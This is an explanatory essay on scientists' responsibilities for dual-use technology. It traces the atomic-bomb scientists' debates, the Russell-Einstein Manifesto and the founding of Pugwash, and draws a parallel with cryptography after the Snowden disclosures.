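# The duties of scientists who build dual-use technology: the atomic-bomb scientists and the Russell-Einstein Manifesto as precedents

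## How the atomic bomb was built and what its scientists argued about

Dual-use technology is knowledge or tools that can be used for both good and harm, and the harmful uses are often military. Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, is the best-known example. It powers electricity plants and produces radioactive isotopes for treating cancer, and within seven years of its discovery the United States had used it to destroy two Japanese cities. The atomic scientists were those who worked on fission and the bomb, and those who later campaigned over nuclear weapons. They argued for decades about what they owed society because of this work. In 2015 the American cryptographer Phillip Rogaway used their history to ask what computer scientists owe society.

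### From fission to Hiroshima

The radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered uranium fission in Germany in December 1938. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch confirmed the finding and told the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who reported it in January 1939, according to the Atomic Archive's *Manhattan Project Chronology*. The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard had been waiting for such a discovery. In September 1933, while crossing a London street, he had realised that an element which released more than one neutron for each neutron it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction, with every split atom setting off others. When he heard the news from Germany, he wrote that fission might lead to large-scale energy and radioactive elements, "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs", according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*.

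In March 1939 Szilard, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and a French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie each found that uranium gives off about two neutrons for every one it absorbs. A chain reaction was therefore possible, and the scientists' first argument began immediately. Szilard wanted to keep the result out of the journals, while Fermi wanted to publish it. Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his team's findings, and the attempt at self-censorship largely failed.

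In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped to draft, warning President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb. Substantial funding came later. Roosevelt approved production of a bomb in January 1942, and that August the US Army set up the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian participation. It employed more than 130,000 people, according to the National Park Service.

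On 2 December 1942 Fermi's group at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the project's laboratory in Chicago, achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a reactor under the stands of a sports field. The same kind of machine can heat water for a power station or turn uranium into plutonium for a bomb. The project built three large reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rarer form of uranium that a uranium bomb needs. Scientists at a third site, Los Alamos in New Mexico, designed the weapons.

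The Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* dates Germany's surrender to 7 May 1945 and the first test of an atomic bomb, known as Trinity, to 16 July. In that test, Los Alamos scientists exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert. Three weeks later, on 6 August, American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. They dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered on 14 August.

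Nobody knows exactly how many people the two bombs killed. *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (Wellerstein, 2020) finds that published figures cluster around two totals. American officials in the 1940s estimated about 110,000 deaths. In the 1970s, Japanese and other scientists raised that to about 210,000 after adding groups the first counts had missed, such as Korean forced labourers and commuters. Wellerstein sees no defensible reason to average the two, and advises writers to say whose number they are using.

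### What divided the scientists

The project began out of fear of a German bomb, but Byers (2002) recounts in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that by 1944 many of its scientists worried more about a nuclear arms race after the war. Even so, few people at Los Alamos asked whether they should continue. Joseph Rotblat, who left in December 1944, was a rare exception. The physicist Richard Feynman later admitted, ruefully, that in the rush to finish the bomb he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

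Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had more time for discussion because they had solved their main technical problems. The younger ones organised seminars on the future of atomic energy, despite army orders to meet only in twos and threes. They debated two questions. The first was whether the United States should bomb a Japanese city. A committee led by the German émigré James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first, but a panel of four senior scientists, including the Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that there was "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

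The scientists also argued about who should control bomb materials after the war and how inspectors could verify an agreement. Bohr had already urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to be open with the Soviet Union about the technology, and Churchill had angrily refused.

The scientists disagreed little about physics. Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory, knew as well as Franck what the bomb would do. He wanted to keep it away from totalitarian governments, and in 1946 he proposed a world police force armed with it. Franck's group expected any such monopoly to be short and thought that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. Compton and Franck disagreed mainly about how far to trust the American government with the weapon, which technical expertise could not settle.

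### The hydrogen bomb and the Bravo test

The United States proposed a plan for international control to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union opposed it. According to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*, negotiations broke down over national security and sovereignty. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. American aircraft detected the radioactivity, and President Truman (1949) announced the explosion to the public, saying it showed once more the need for enforceable international control.

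The United States now had to decide whether to respond by building a far more powerful weapon. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, or H-bomb, uses an atomic bomb to trigger the fusion of light atoms, and can be hundreds or thousands of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In October 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a two-day meeting of the scientists who advised the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. According to a Department of Energy history, they recommended more atomic bombs but not the H-bomb. Edward Teller, another veteran of the Manhattan Project, disagreed, and Truman sided with him on 31 January 1950.

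The first full test of a hydrogen bomb, code-named Mike, took place in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. It released as much energy as 10.4 million tons of TNT, roughly 700 times the Hiroshima explosion. Time notes that the device weighed 82 tons and that no aircraft could have delivered it.

The Bravo test on 1 March 1954 did more than Mike to make the H-bomb a public issue. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the device, set off at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, produced 15. The explosion threw up pulverised coral, and radioactive fallout came down on inhabited islands. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), American forces evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders only two days after the explosion, when the fallout had already settled on them. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body, describes Bravo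 as the only American nuclear test that promptly harmed civilian populations.

The US government had meant to keep the test quiet, but that became impossible when the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, came home with radiation sickness. The boat had been working 14 miles outside the danger zone marked by the US Navy, and its crew of 23 had received no warning. Later research put their exposure at 290 roentgens, when the limit for the Atomic Energy Commission's own staff was 3.9. One of the men, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of liver disease, which the radiation may have made worse. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, tried to calm the public but told reporters that an H-bomb could destroy any city.

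The fallout also revealed how the bomb had produced most of its energy. Rotblat, by then a medical physicist in London, met a Japanese scientist who had analysed the dust from the boat. About 60% of it consisted of rare-earth isotopes, which splitting atoms leave behind. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) describes how Rotblat deduced from this that most of Bravo's energy had come from a final stage of fission, and that he had badly understated the bomb's power when he explained it on British television. He published his conclusion despite official opposition.

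### The people who recur

Nine names come up again and again in the later argument.

- Leo Szilard fled Germany in 1933, pressed for an American bomb in 1939, and by 1945 was petitioning against its use on Japan.
- Niels Bohr, a Nobel laureate, talked to colleagues at Los Alamos about the coming arms race and tried to persuade heads of government to prevent it.
- James Franck had served in the German unit that first used chlorine gas in the First World War, a choice his friend Bohr criticised harshly and Franck came to regret, as John Mark Hansen tells it in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*.
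- J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, supported using the bomb in 1945, opposed the H-bomb in 1949, and later lost his security clearance.
- Edward Teller, born in Hungary like Szilard, championed the H-bomb and, in the 1980s, President Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles.
- Hans Bethe led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos and in 1997 wrote to President Clinton to argue against a new round of weapons development.
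- Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, gave up nuclear physics for medicine and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, the international conferences of scientists on nuclear danger that began in 1957.
- Bertrand Russell, a British philosopher and mathematician and a leading pacifist in the First World War, wrote the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of July 1955, a public warning about nuclear war.
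- Albert Einstein lent his name to the 1939 letter and, days before his final illness, to the Manifesto.

Many of the best-known scientists who worked on disarmament had helped build the bomb. The Department of Energy lists Szilard, Franck, Bethe and Rotblat among the people of the Manhattan Project, and scientists from its Chicago laboratory started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the disarmament movement's main journal. However, Rogaway (2015) writes in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* that, with few exceptions, the scientists who worked on disarmament were not the ones who had built the bomb. The claim matters because he builds a parallel on it, in which other computer scientists turned the internet into a means of surveillance and cryptographers are the colleagues who could help undo it.

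### Cryptography and the Snowden disclosures

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping communication and data secret or unaltered when an adversary wants to read or tamper with them. Its best-known tool, encryption, scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. Other tools let the recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. Cryptographers design such methods and try to break them, and academic cryptographers also try to prove mathematically how hard the methods are to break.

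Cryptography is a computing example of dual use. Encryption that protects a bank transfer can protect an army's orders or a criminal's plans just as well, and skill at breaking codes helps both engineers who repair weak systems and spies who exploit them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, whose 1976 paper opened much of the modern field, intended their work for uses that included cash dispensers and computer terminals. Governments also use cryptographic skills for spying. Rogaway cites a 2013 budget of $10.3 billion for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping and codebreaking service, including $1 billion for breaking codes and exploiting the results. He considers an agency employee who hacks a maker of SIM cards to steal its keys as much a cryptographer as a university theorist.

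In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The first documents revealed two programmes. Under one, the NSA collected Americans' telephone metadata in bulk, which showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. The other collected the contents of emails and calls, and could target only foreigners whom the government reasonably believed to be abroad.

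The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, explains how the second programme worked. In the part called PRISM, the government sent an internet company an identifier such as an email address, and the company had to hand over the messages to and from it. In the "upstream" part, the NSA collected messages in transit, and the companies that carry the traffic had to help. Each year a special court approved the categories of information and the rules, but not the individual targets. The programme also collected Americans' messages whenever they wrote to a target.

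According to EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014), the board found in January 2014 that the phone programme had "not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists" and that bulk records could expose highly sensitive information, and a majority found that the law did not permit the collection. By contrast, the board called the foreign programme valuable and found no sign of intentional abuse, though it thought parts of the programme came close to the constitutional limit.

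Mass surveillance means the routine collection of whole populations' communications by states or companies. The phone programme comes much closer to this than the foreign one, which at least began with chosen targets. Rogaway concludes more broadly from the disclosures that ordinary people have almost no privacy when they communicate electronically, and that a field whose most basic aim is secure communication has therefore failed. He reports that most of his colleagues did not think the disclosures had anything to do with them.

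### Five views of a scientist's duty

The atomic scientists and later writers have held five main views of what scientists owe the world. Some of these views are compatible, and some people moved from one to another, as Szilard did within six years.

- Scientists have no special say over how others use their work, and that decision belongs to governments and the public.
- Scientists should build a dangerous technology first if a worse power might otherwise get it.
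- Scientists who understand a danger before other people do must warn the public and advise governments.
- Scientists must refuse to take part in some kinds of work.
- Scientists must change what their field studies, so that its everyday technical work serves society.

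## What the Russell-Einstein Manifesto says and how it was written

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto is a short statement that Bertrand Russell read to the press in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories, all of them scientists except Russell, warned that a war with H-bombs might end the human race. They urged governments to settle their disputes without war and called on scientists to hold a conference on the danger. That conference met two years later in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Russell wrote nearly all of the text, taking most of it from a radio talk he had given at Christmas 1954.

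### "Man's Peril"

Russell asked the BBC for airtime in July 1954, four months after the Bravo test. A producer agreed, but in November the BBC told him that a journalist and the runner Roger Bannister would speak after him, so that listeners could hear from three generations. Russell answered that he had meant to make "an exceedingly solemn appeal to mankind" and that the BBC could easily find some other old man. The BBC dropped the other two talks. He spoke on 23 December, straight after the nine o'clock news, to six or seven million people, according to the editors' notes in McMaster University's *Man’s Peril* (2019). The Spectator's reviewer found the talk "infinitely more disturbing than 1984" (*Television and Radio*, 1954).

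Russell's proposal in the talk was diplomatic. He compared the two sides in the Cold War to duellists who both want to call off the fight but cannot say so without looking like cowards, so friends of both have to step in. He hoped that neutral countries would do this, and an early draft named India. They would appoint experts to report on what an H-bomb war would do, then ask each great power whether it agreed. Scientists' only role in this plan was to write the report.

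Few people could accuse Russell of Communist sympathies. He had attacked the Soviet system since 1920, and in the late 1940s he seemed willing, at least in private, to coerce the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic energy. Bone (2001), in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, traces how the Soviet atomic test of 1949 slowly changed his mind.

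### From the broadcast to the Manifesto

Russell received many letters in response to the talk, including two proposing that scientists act together. On 21 January 1955 the German physicist Max Born proposed that Nobel laureates sign a similar warning. Born had never worked on nuclear physics, but wrote that he felt "responsible for what physics has collectively done". Ten days later Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had refused to keep his chain-reaction results secret in 1939 and was now a prominent Communist, proposed an international conference of scientists. Russell told Time that Joliot-Curie's letter had prompted the Manifesto. *Taking a Stand* (Nickerson, 2013), a study of the scientists' letters to Russell, credits Born.

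Russell at first wanted a declaration by a few famous people with no common politics rather than a conference. Joliot-Curie was president of the World Federation of Scientific Workers, which was well known for its Soviet sympathies, and Russell probably expected few Western scientists to attend a meeting it organised. He proposed the declaration to Einstein on 11 February, and Einstein replied, in a letter quoted by British Pugwash (2011), that he agreed "with every word". Einstein was willing to include Communists such as Joliot-Curie if people from the other side balanced them.

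Russell then edited a typescript of "Man's Peril" into a joint statement. At Joliot-Curie's suggestion he discussed it with Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist in London, and the draft changed a good deal.

| | "Man's Peril", December 1954 | The Manifesto, July 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest bomb that could be built | 25,000 times Hiroshima | 2,500 times Hiroshima |
| An H-bomb war and the human race | "quite likely" to end it | "might quite possibly" end it |
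| What follows if people cannot forget their quarrels | universal death | the risk of universal death |
| Who should examine the danger | experts appointed by neutral countries | a conference of scientists |
| A ban on nuclear weapons | would not survive a war | would not survive a war, but welcome as a first step |

The last two changes were concessions. Joliot-Curie wanted the conference, so the Manifesto's one direct request to scientists came from him, not Russell or Einstein. Russell had repeatedly opposed the Communist campaign to ban the bomb, and admitted to the American geneticist Hermann Muller that he had added the passage welcoming a ban "to conciliate Communist opinion".

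Russell sent the draft to Einstein on 5 April. Einstein agreed to sign in a three-sentence reply dated 11 April, which McMaster University reproduces in *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*. He died on 18 April. Russell heard the news from the pilot on a flight from Rome to Paris and thought the plan had collapsed, until he found Einstein's letter at his hotel.

Einstein's death also fixed the wording, because Russell could not change the text and keep Einstein's signature. Joliot-Curie accepted this in principle when he met Russell in Paris, but he pressed for changes until the eve of publication. They settled on footnotes. Joliot-Curie added "as a means of settling differences between States" to the question of whether mankind will renounce war. His wording left out civil wars and revolutions. He also wanted any limits on national sovereignty to be "agreed by all and in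 the interests of all". Muller, by contrast, added a footnote that matched the Western position at the disarmament talks. He took the manifesto's mention of a general reduction of armaments to mean a balanced reduction of all of them, whereas the Soviet Union, which had more troops, wanted every power to cut its forces by the same proportion.

### Who signed and who refused

Russell had sent Einstein a list of fifteen possible signatories. Only five signed: Born, Joliot-Curie, the British physicist Cecil Powell, the Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa and the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld. Muller, Joseph Rotblat, the American chemist Linus Pauling and the American physicist Percy Bridgman joined later. Bridgman had written an essay against the idea that scientists have special duties. All eleven signatories except Infeld and Rotblat had won Nobel Prizes, though Russell's was for literature.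 Infeld was the only one from a Communist country, because the Soviet and Chinese scientists on the list did not sign. Russell mistook Born's letter of acceptance for a refusal and left his name off the first release.

Some of those who refused to sign thought a statement would add nothing. Niels Bohr, who had pressed Roosevelt and Churchill for openness in 1944, told Russell that the perils were "now common knowledge" and asked what new information the signatories could offer. He also worried that the statement would distract attention from a United Nations conference that summer. Lord Adrian, a British physiologist, wrote that a major war with H-bombs would bring back the dark ages and that nobody needed scientists to point this out. Russell had quoted Adrian's warnings in his broadcast, and later called Adrian's refusal his "most personal disappointment".

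Adrian also thought that signing would make him look partial, because he was involved in studying the effects of H-bombs. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha declined for the same reason but offered to reconsider when his group had finished its work. The Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli doubted that physicists agreed enough among themselves or that scientists alone had the moral authority to influence governments.

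Other scientists objected to Communist involvement. Harold Urey, an American chemist, disliked "Communists from the democratic countries", presumably Joliot-Curie and Powell. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn thought that the Soviet side had used such resolutions as propaganda. Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of fission, was preparing a similar appeal with Born and feared that Communist co-signatories would damage it. He and Born issued theirs, the Mainau Declaration, six days after Russell's, with eighteen sponsors, all from the Western side.

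Nickerson gives five reasons scientists refused to sign, and none was that Russell had exaggerated the danger. The scientists disagreed about whether a public statement would be useful and how much it would harm them. One of them, the cancer researcher Alexander Haddow, wrote to Russell after the manifesto was published that he wondered whether he had failed in his duty.

### The press conference at Caxton Hall

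Russell first booked a small room at Caxton Hall in Westminster because he expected little interest. By Saturday 9 July he had had to move to the largest room, and reporters filled it. He had also become nervous about technical questions. Rotblat (1998) recalls in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* that he was on holiday in an Irish village when the police told him to ring Russell, who wanted him to chair the meeting. Rotblat was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project.

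Russell sent the text to heads of government with a letter asking each to comment publicly. Newspapers around the world covered the manifesto, and hundreds of letters of support arrived. According to History News Network's *Einstein, Russell, and the Bomb*, a fiftieth-anniversary essay, journalists were sceptical at first but changed their minds, partly because Einstein had signed so near his death. Other reactions were hostile, including some from scientists who had declined to sign.

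### The first Pugwash conference

The organisers planned to meet in New Delhi, where Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru had offered to host them. Russell cancelled the meeting after the Suez crisis and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in late 1956, leaving the group without a venue or money. The Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis offered to pay if they met in Monaco or on his yacht, but Russell refused his money.

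They turned instead to Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist who had written within days of the Manifesto's release. Eaton paid for travel and accommodation on the condition that the scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, his birthplace. Some of the organisers had taken his letter for a hoax, because British children knew Captain Pugwash as a cartoon pirate. Eaton was a famous capitalist and friendly with Soviet leaders, so Russell and Rotblat insisted on controlling the programme and the publicity.

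They invited 64 scientists, of whom 30 accepted and 22 came. Rotblat attributed many refusals to other engagements. Some scientists suspected a political motive, and a small minority said that scientists had no business meddling in such matters. The participants came from ten countries and included seven Americans, among them Leo Szilard, and three Soviet scientists. Russell was too frail to travel and sent a recorded message.

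The sessions began in July 1957 in a Masonic lodge that doubled as the village schoolhouse, and the organisers kept reporters out so that people could speak freely. At the first session, the interpreter for the head of the Soviet group added party propaganda to his translation. Eugene Rabinowitch, the Russian-born editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed this out and gave the correct version. Rotblat had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, three working groups all made progress. They covered radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists. The delegates set up a committee to arrange more conferences, and those conferences later played some part in negotiations over nuclear testing.

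### The argument of the Manifesto

The official text, Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), begins with the call for a conference. The signatories then say they are speaking as "members of the species Man" and not for any nation or creed. They ask readers to put aside their feelings about Communism for the moment, because everyone is in the same danger and might avert it together. They say the question is now how to prevent a war that would be disastrous for both sides, rather than how one side can win, since neither can.

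The Russell-Einstein Manifesto next argues that the public misunderstands the danger because it thinks of H-bombs only as destroying cities. The world might recover within a few centuries from the loss of London, New York and Moscow, but the Bravo test had shown that fallout could spread destruction much further. A bomb that explodes near the ground or under water throws radioactive particles into the upper air, and they come down as dust or rain. Nobody knew how far the particles might travel. The signatories feared that if the two sides used many bombs, everyone would die, a minority at once and the rest slowly, from disease.

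Because this was uncertain, Russell relied on expert opinion. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto says that the best authorities are unanimous that an H-bomb war might end the human race, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". It adds that experts' views do not seem to depend on their politics.

This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the Manifesto names no authorities. The broadcast had named Adrian, who studied nerves, and two retired air marshals, Sir John Slessor and Sir Philip Joubert, none of whom was a specialist in fallout. Both air marshals were gloomy about a war, but Slessor had called the existence of H-bombs "a reason for real hope and encouragement", and Joubert thought they might keep the peace. Rotblat, who kept Russell informed, was a better authority than any of them because he had worked out from Japanese data how much fallout Bravo produced.

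The signatories then pose their central question: "Shall we put an end to the human race: or shall mankind renounce war?" They concede that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". They also think people avoid the question because "mankind" is abstract and few can picture their own children and grandchildren dying.

The signatories call it illusory to hope, as many people did, that countries could ban the weapons without giving up war. They argue that once a war began, both sides would start building H-bombs, whatever they had promised in peacetime, because a side without them would lose to a side that had them. A ban could still reduce tension and the fear of surprise attack if each side believed the other was keeping to it, so the signatories would welcome one, though "only as a first step".

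The obvious objection is that nuclear weapons might prevent war by making it too dangerous to start, as the two air marshals believed. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto never discusses this objection, although Russell took it seriously. In a private typescript he wrote after East-West talks failed in late 1955, he argued that giving up nuclear weapons would give the Soviet Union a large military advantage, and that the world owed its peace to both sides having them.

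The Manifesto ends by inviting scientists and the public to support a resolution urging governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war cannot serve their purposes and to find peaceful means of settling all their disputes. Siegbahn had complained that American and Soviet leaders already said they wanted peace, so another resolution would change little. Jason Dawsey makes a related criticism in the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* (2023). He finds the Manifesto's aim of abolishing war hugely ambitious but its politics moderate, and says it gives ordinary readers almost nothing to do.

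### A bomb 2,500 times as powerful as Hiroshima

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto says, on "very good authority", that a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb could now be made. Rotblat puts the Hiroshima bomb at 15 kilotons, or 15,000 tons of TNT, so the larger bomb would be 37.5 megatons. The largest bomb tested by 1955, Bravo, was 15 megatons, which is 1,000 times as powerful as Hiroshima but less than half the Manifesto's figure.

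The number probably comes from the American physicist Ralph Lapp. According to the editorial notes to "Man's Peril", he said in May 1954 that bigger explosions bring diminishing returns beyond 50 megatons, or 2,500 Hiroshimas, which implies a Hiroshima bomb of 20 kilotons. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested. That is 2,500 times Hiroshima by Lapp's reckoning and about 3,300 times by Rotblat's, so the Manifesto's claim was sound. The broadcast's figure of 25,000 would have meant a bomb of at least 375 megatons, and no country has tested one close to that size.

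### Could nuclear war end the human race?

The signatories said only that extinction was possible, and later research supports their fear of a worldwide catastrophe more than their fear of extinction. It has also identified a danger they did not mention, damage to the climate. Spaulding's (2025) seventieth-anniversary essay for the Union of Concerned Scientists, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, cites studies in which even a limited war between India and Pakistan cuts China's agricultural output by up to 21% over four years. In another model, an attack on American missile silos spreads fallout over most of the continental United States. Spaulding expects nuclear war to cause mass starvation and economic collapse far from the explosions. This would be a disaster for countries that took no part in the war, as Russell had warned, but would fall short of human extinction.

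Spaulding considers the Manifesto at least as relevant now as in 1955, when three countries had nuclear weapons. Nine have them today, and nearly all are modernising their arsenals. But Spaulding adds that the number of warheads worldwide has fallen dramatically since the height of the Cold War, and credits arms control agreements with much of the reduction. The signatories saw such agreements as a first step towards abolishing war. Governments have made agreements without renouncing war, and because there has been no world war since, we don't know whether the agreements would survive one.

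### What the Manifesto asks of scientists

The Manifesto asks scientists to meet and assess the danger, and to discuss and support its resolution. It does not tell other scientists to warn the public, though the signatories set an example by doing so. It does not ask anyone to stop building weapons, leave a laboratory, reveal secrets or choose different research, and it does not use the words "duty" or "responsibility". Russell wrote in a letter to Einstein that scientists had a special responsibility because their work had "unintentionally caused our present dangers", but he left this out of the Manifesto.

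Later writers often credit the Manifesto with more than it says. In *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, Kraft and Sachse (2020) write that the signatories called for an end to the arms race and to nuclear tests. The text makes no demand about testing and mentions the Bikini test only as evidence about fallout. According to Bone, Russell was reluctant to oppose testing at the time. Spaulding describes the Manifesto as a plea to humankind and not to heads of state, yet its resolution addresses governments, and Russell mailed the Manifesto to their leaders. Phillip Rogaway urges cryptographers to choose their research for its effect on society, a duty that also goes well beyond anything the eleven signed.

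Russell sometimes took a narrow view of the scientist's task. He told Muller that the proposed conference should not discuss how to avoid war, since scientists had "no special competence" in politics. In a later speech he said that scientists would fulfill their collective responsibility by explaining clearly what a nuclear war would involve, and that anyone who wanted to do more should act as a citizen. But in an unpublished statement that Nickerson quotes, he wanted scientists to make known the facts that offend the powerful and use them to build "movements of mass resistance in all countries".

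## The view that scientists have no special say over how their work is used

Many scientists have believed that they owe society sound knowledge, and that the public and its government should decide how to use it. The case for this view has three premises.

- A discovery has many uses, good and bad, and nobody can make the discovery without making all of them possible.
- Technical skill gives nobody political authority.
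- In a democracy, the people or the government they elect decide how the country uses its power.

If all three are true, a nuclear physicist has no more say over the use of an atomic bomb than a nurse or a farmer does.

Fission fits the first premise, because a power station and a bomb both depend on a chain reaction. George Harrison, the dean of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in Physics Today that people cannot pick and choose among the truths of science.

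Oppenheimer (1948), in *Physics in the Contemporary World*, argued that skill in physics does not make anyone good at politics. Physicists can trust their results because experiments and colleagues soon expose mistakes. Nobody can run experiments on how to secure peace, so a wrong idea about it can survive for years. A physicist who takes up politics therefore leaves behind the methods that made him reliable. Oppenheimer thought that scientists sometimes used talk of their responsibility as an excuse to meddle in subjects they had no patience to learn. He said that a scientist's true responsibility was "to the integrity and vigor of his science". But he did not think this left physicists with a clear conscience, and in the same lecture he said that they had "known sin".

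The democratic premise gives the view most of its moral force. Scientists who withhold a weapon from an elected government, or try to control how it uses one, replace the voters' judgement with their own, and the voters cannot remove them. Scientists also disagree with one another, as Compton and Franck did, so a rule that scientists should decide would not settle which of them to follow. Science for Peace, a Canadian peace organisation, says its members often hear a version of this argument, that scientists are only employees, that society makes the decisions, and that it would be arrogant of scientists to interfere. The public may also find it convenient to blame scientists. In *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist*, a 1956 essay, the mathematician Jacob Bronowski complained that people who say "They have done this" are trying to shift responsibility for their own decisions onto scientists.

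The view has a mild and a strict version. In the mild version, scientists have the same say and the same right to campaign as everyone else. In the strict version, they should stay out of decisions about use altogether. The premises support the mild version much better, but in 1945 some atomic scientists argued for the strict one.

### The scientific panel's advice

In June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the American government on the bomb, asked four physicists how the country should first use it. They were Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who ran a large laboratory at Berkeley. Their reply, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), was less than two pages long.

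The four scientists first advised the government to tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that atomic weapons might soon be ready, and to ask for suggestions on how to cooperate. They then reported that their colleagues disagreed with one another about how to use the bomb. Some wanted only a demonstration, while others wanted to use it in the way most likely to make Japan surrender. The four sided with military use. They ended by saying that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

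One defence of this combination is that the government had asked for the panel's opinion, and giving advice is not the same as claiming a right to decide. But most of the advice was not technical. The panel appealed to a duty to save American lives, and preferred the view of colleagues who expected military use to improve international relations. Its most technical statement, that it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", was partly a guess about Japan's leaders. No one at the Manhattan Project had seriously tried to design such a demonstration. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, says that the project's scientists put enormous effort into making the bombs deadlier and none into using them to end the war without bloodshed.

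The Interim Committee agreed with the panel on 21 June, according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's information office. It decided that the United States should use the bomb on a war plant surrounded by other buildings, as soon as possible and without warning. It followed less of the panel's diplomatic advice. At the coming Potsdam conference, Truman was to tell the Soviet Union about American plans to use a new type of weapon on Japan.

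Oppenheimer, who had signed the report for the panel, emphasized the scientists' position more after the war. In his farewell speech, published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, he told his colleagues that the issues "involve us more, perhaps than any other group in the world". He did not strictly contradict the panel, because a group can be more involved in a problem without having more authority over it. But it is hard to see why people so deeply involved should keep their opinions to themselves.

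### Szilard and Teller, July 1945

Szilard thought that wartime secrecy gave the scientists a greater duty to speak. He was collecting signatures for a petition that asked Truman, on moral grounds, not to use the bomb on Japan at that stage of the war, and he sent copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* pointed out that the American people did not know they faced a choice. Those who had worked on atomic power were "a sample of the population", Szilard wrote, and "they alone are in a position to form an opinion".

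Szilard was claiming that physicists were the only citizens who knew enough to object, not that they were wiser than other Americans. His description of them as a "sample" of the population is the weak point, since people who had chosen to build a bomb were hardly typical of the country. They also knew far more about the weapon than about the war or Japan's willingness to surrender.

Szilard admitted that the petition was unlikely to change events, but he wanted the scientists' opposition on record. Many of his colleagues blamed individual Germans for not protesting against their country's crimes, and did not accept the excuse that protest would have been useless. Szilard pointed out that those Germans would have risked their lives or their freedom by protesting, while he and his colleagues risked only annoying the people in charge of the project.

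Teller, who was at Los Alamos, disagreed. He was probably replying to an earlier conversation with Szilard and not to the covering letter, since he refers to that conversation and Wellerstein dates his reply to 2 July, though the Atomic Archive dates it to 4 July. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, begins by saying that he has no hope of clearing his conscience and that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls". He admits that he worked on the bomb because the problems interested him.

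He argued that countries cannot outlaw a single weapon, because they will use the most decisive weapons in a real conflict, regardless of any agreement. The only hope was to get rid of war. People would want to do that if they understood that the next war would be fatal, so they had to learn the facts about the bomb. For this purpose, he wrote, "actual combat use might even be the best thing". The accident that the scientists had worked out "this dreadful thing" should not give them a voice in how it was used. That responsibility belonged to the people as a whole. He therefore called ending the secrecy about the broad issues "the only cause for which I feel entitled in doing something".

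Teller's position has two problems. First, he denied that scientists should have a voice in how the bomb was used, yet he suggested that using it in combat might be best. Second, he expected the secrecy to end only when the military situation allowed, which in practice meant after the bombing. The public could not take responsibility for a decision it heard about afterwards, so Szilard's argument from secrecy still stands, at least for the first use of the bomb.

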